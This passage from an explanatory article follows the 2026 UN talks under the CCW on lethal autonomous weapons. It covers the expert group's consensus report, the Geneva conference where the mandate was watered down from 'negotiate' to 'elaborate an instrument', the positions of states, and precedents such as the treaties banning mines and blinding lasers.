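China said much less at the same meeting. It welcomed the expert group's work and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Its 2022 working paper for the group proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include acting without human control throughout a mission and being impossible to stop once started. A drone out of contact could have both features. But the list also includes killing indiscriminately and learning in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon had to have every feature on the list, the ban would cover very few real weapons. For example, it might not cover a drone with a timer that switched it off after half an hour.

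### What the experts agreed

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply, covers testing and accountability, and calls for human judgment and control. According to Italy's statement in the UN transcript, people can exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could well include limits set before launch, so the text leaves room for weapons that nobody can contact during an attack.

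States reached consensus by removing some of the details. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should apply their judgment. France said the text still lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, although the December 2025 draft had included one. That limit matters most when a machine is out of contact, because a commander's approval means little if the software can change the approved mission.

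In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already noted that the draft report lacked two of the ICRC's main demands: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a provision, included earlier but since removed, that limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC warned that without a ban, states might use weapons that target people in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals might get hold of them.

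Both demands would work at any speed and without a radio link, because engineers and commanders can apply them before launch. This makes them more useful for the two difficult cases than a general promise of human control. But it also means they would forbid some weapons outright, which is one reason to expect resistance.

The United States praised the September report but said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. It suggested forming smaller groups on legal and technical subjects and having states voluntarily share what they do in practice. India also wanted more discussion and warned against rules that stigmatised new technology or held back legitimate research.

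### The Geneva conference

The 128 states in the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the report. Seven (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW, within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

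The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Magnus Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, followed the closed-door talks. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text weakened.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
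| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol would bind the states that joined it, but an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. States put off that choice until the expert group finishes drafting in 2028. According to Løvold, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

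Most states wanted more than this. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. Worldwide, the campaign counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

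The opponents' main argument was that the laws of war are already sufficient. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) attributes this argument to the United States, Russia and Israel. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with those laws, and the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report summarised in *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

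The argument that existing law is enough has some merit, since a commander who sends a drone to kill everyone in a village commits a crime whether or not a treaty mentions drones. But existing law doesn't clearly define when an attack by such a weapon begins, or limit how old a commander's information may be when the weapon fires. The American request for more time to explain how the rules apply is a sign that they are unclear. Without agreed answers, each state will choose its own, and those that expect to fight under heavy jamming have good reason to choose lenient ones.

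Wesley and Poynton object in Small Wars Journal that international limits matter only if they can be verified and cheating has consequences. A limit on time or area would be hard to verify, because inspectors would need to see the software and the enemy could change it the next day. A ban on a whole type of weapon might be somewhat easier to verify by examining captured drones, as Ukrainian experts have done. Still, states accept many rules of war that nobody can verify in advance, including the ban on attacking civilians, and use them to judge conduct afterwards.

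Supporters of a treaty argued mainly that time was running out. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for binding rules "before it is too late", and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had warned in August of a race towards greater autonomy.

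The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement".

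Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue one outside the CCW. That would remove Russia's veto, but probably also leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. At the September meeting, South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks between several forums.

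Blinding lasers offer campaigners a more hopeful precedent, because states banned them under the CCW in 1995, before armies had used them widely. But armies could easily do without blinding lasers. Autonomous drones can hit a target after jamming has cut the link, a problem Russia and Ukraine face every day. Under a treaty that banned every attack made out of contact, both would have to give up that ability during a war. Under a narrower treaty that banned attacks on people but allowed attacks on tanks and radars, they would have to give up less, and the treaty would still settle part of what a commander may do when nobody can reach the drone.
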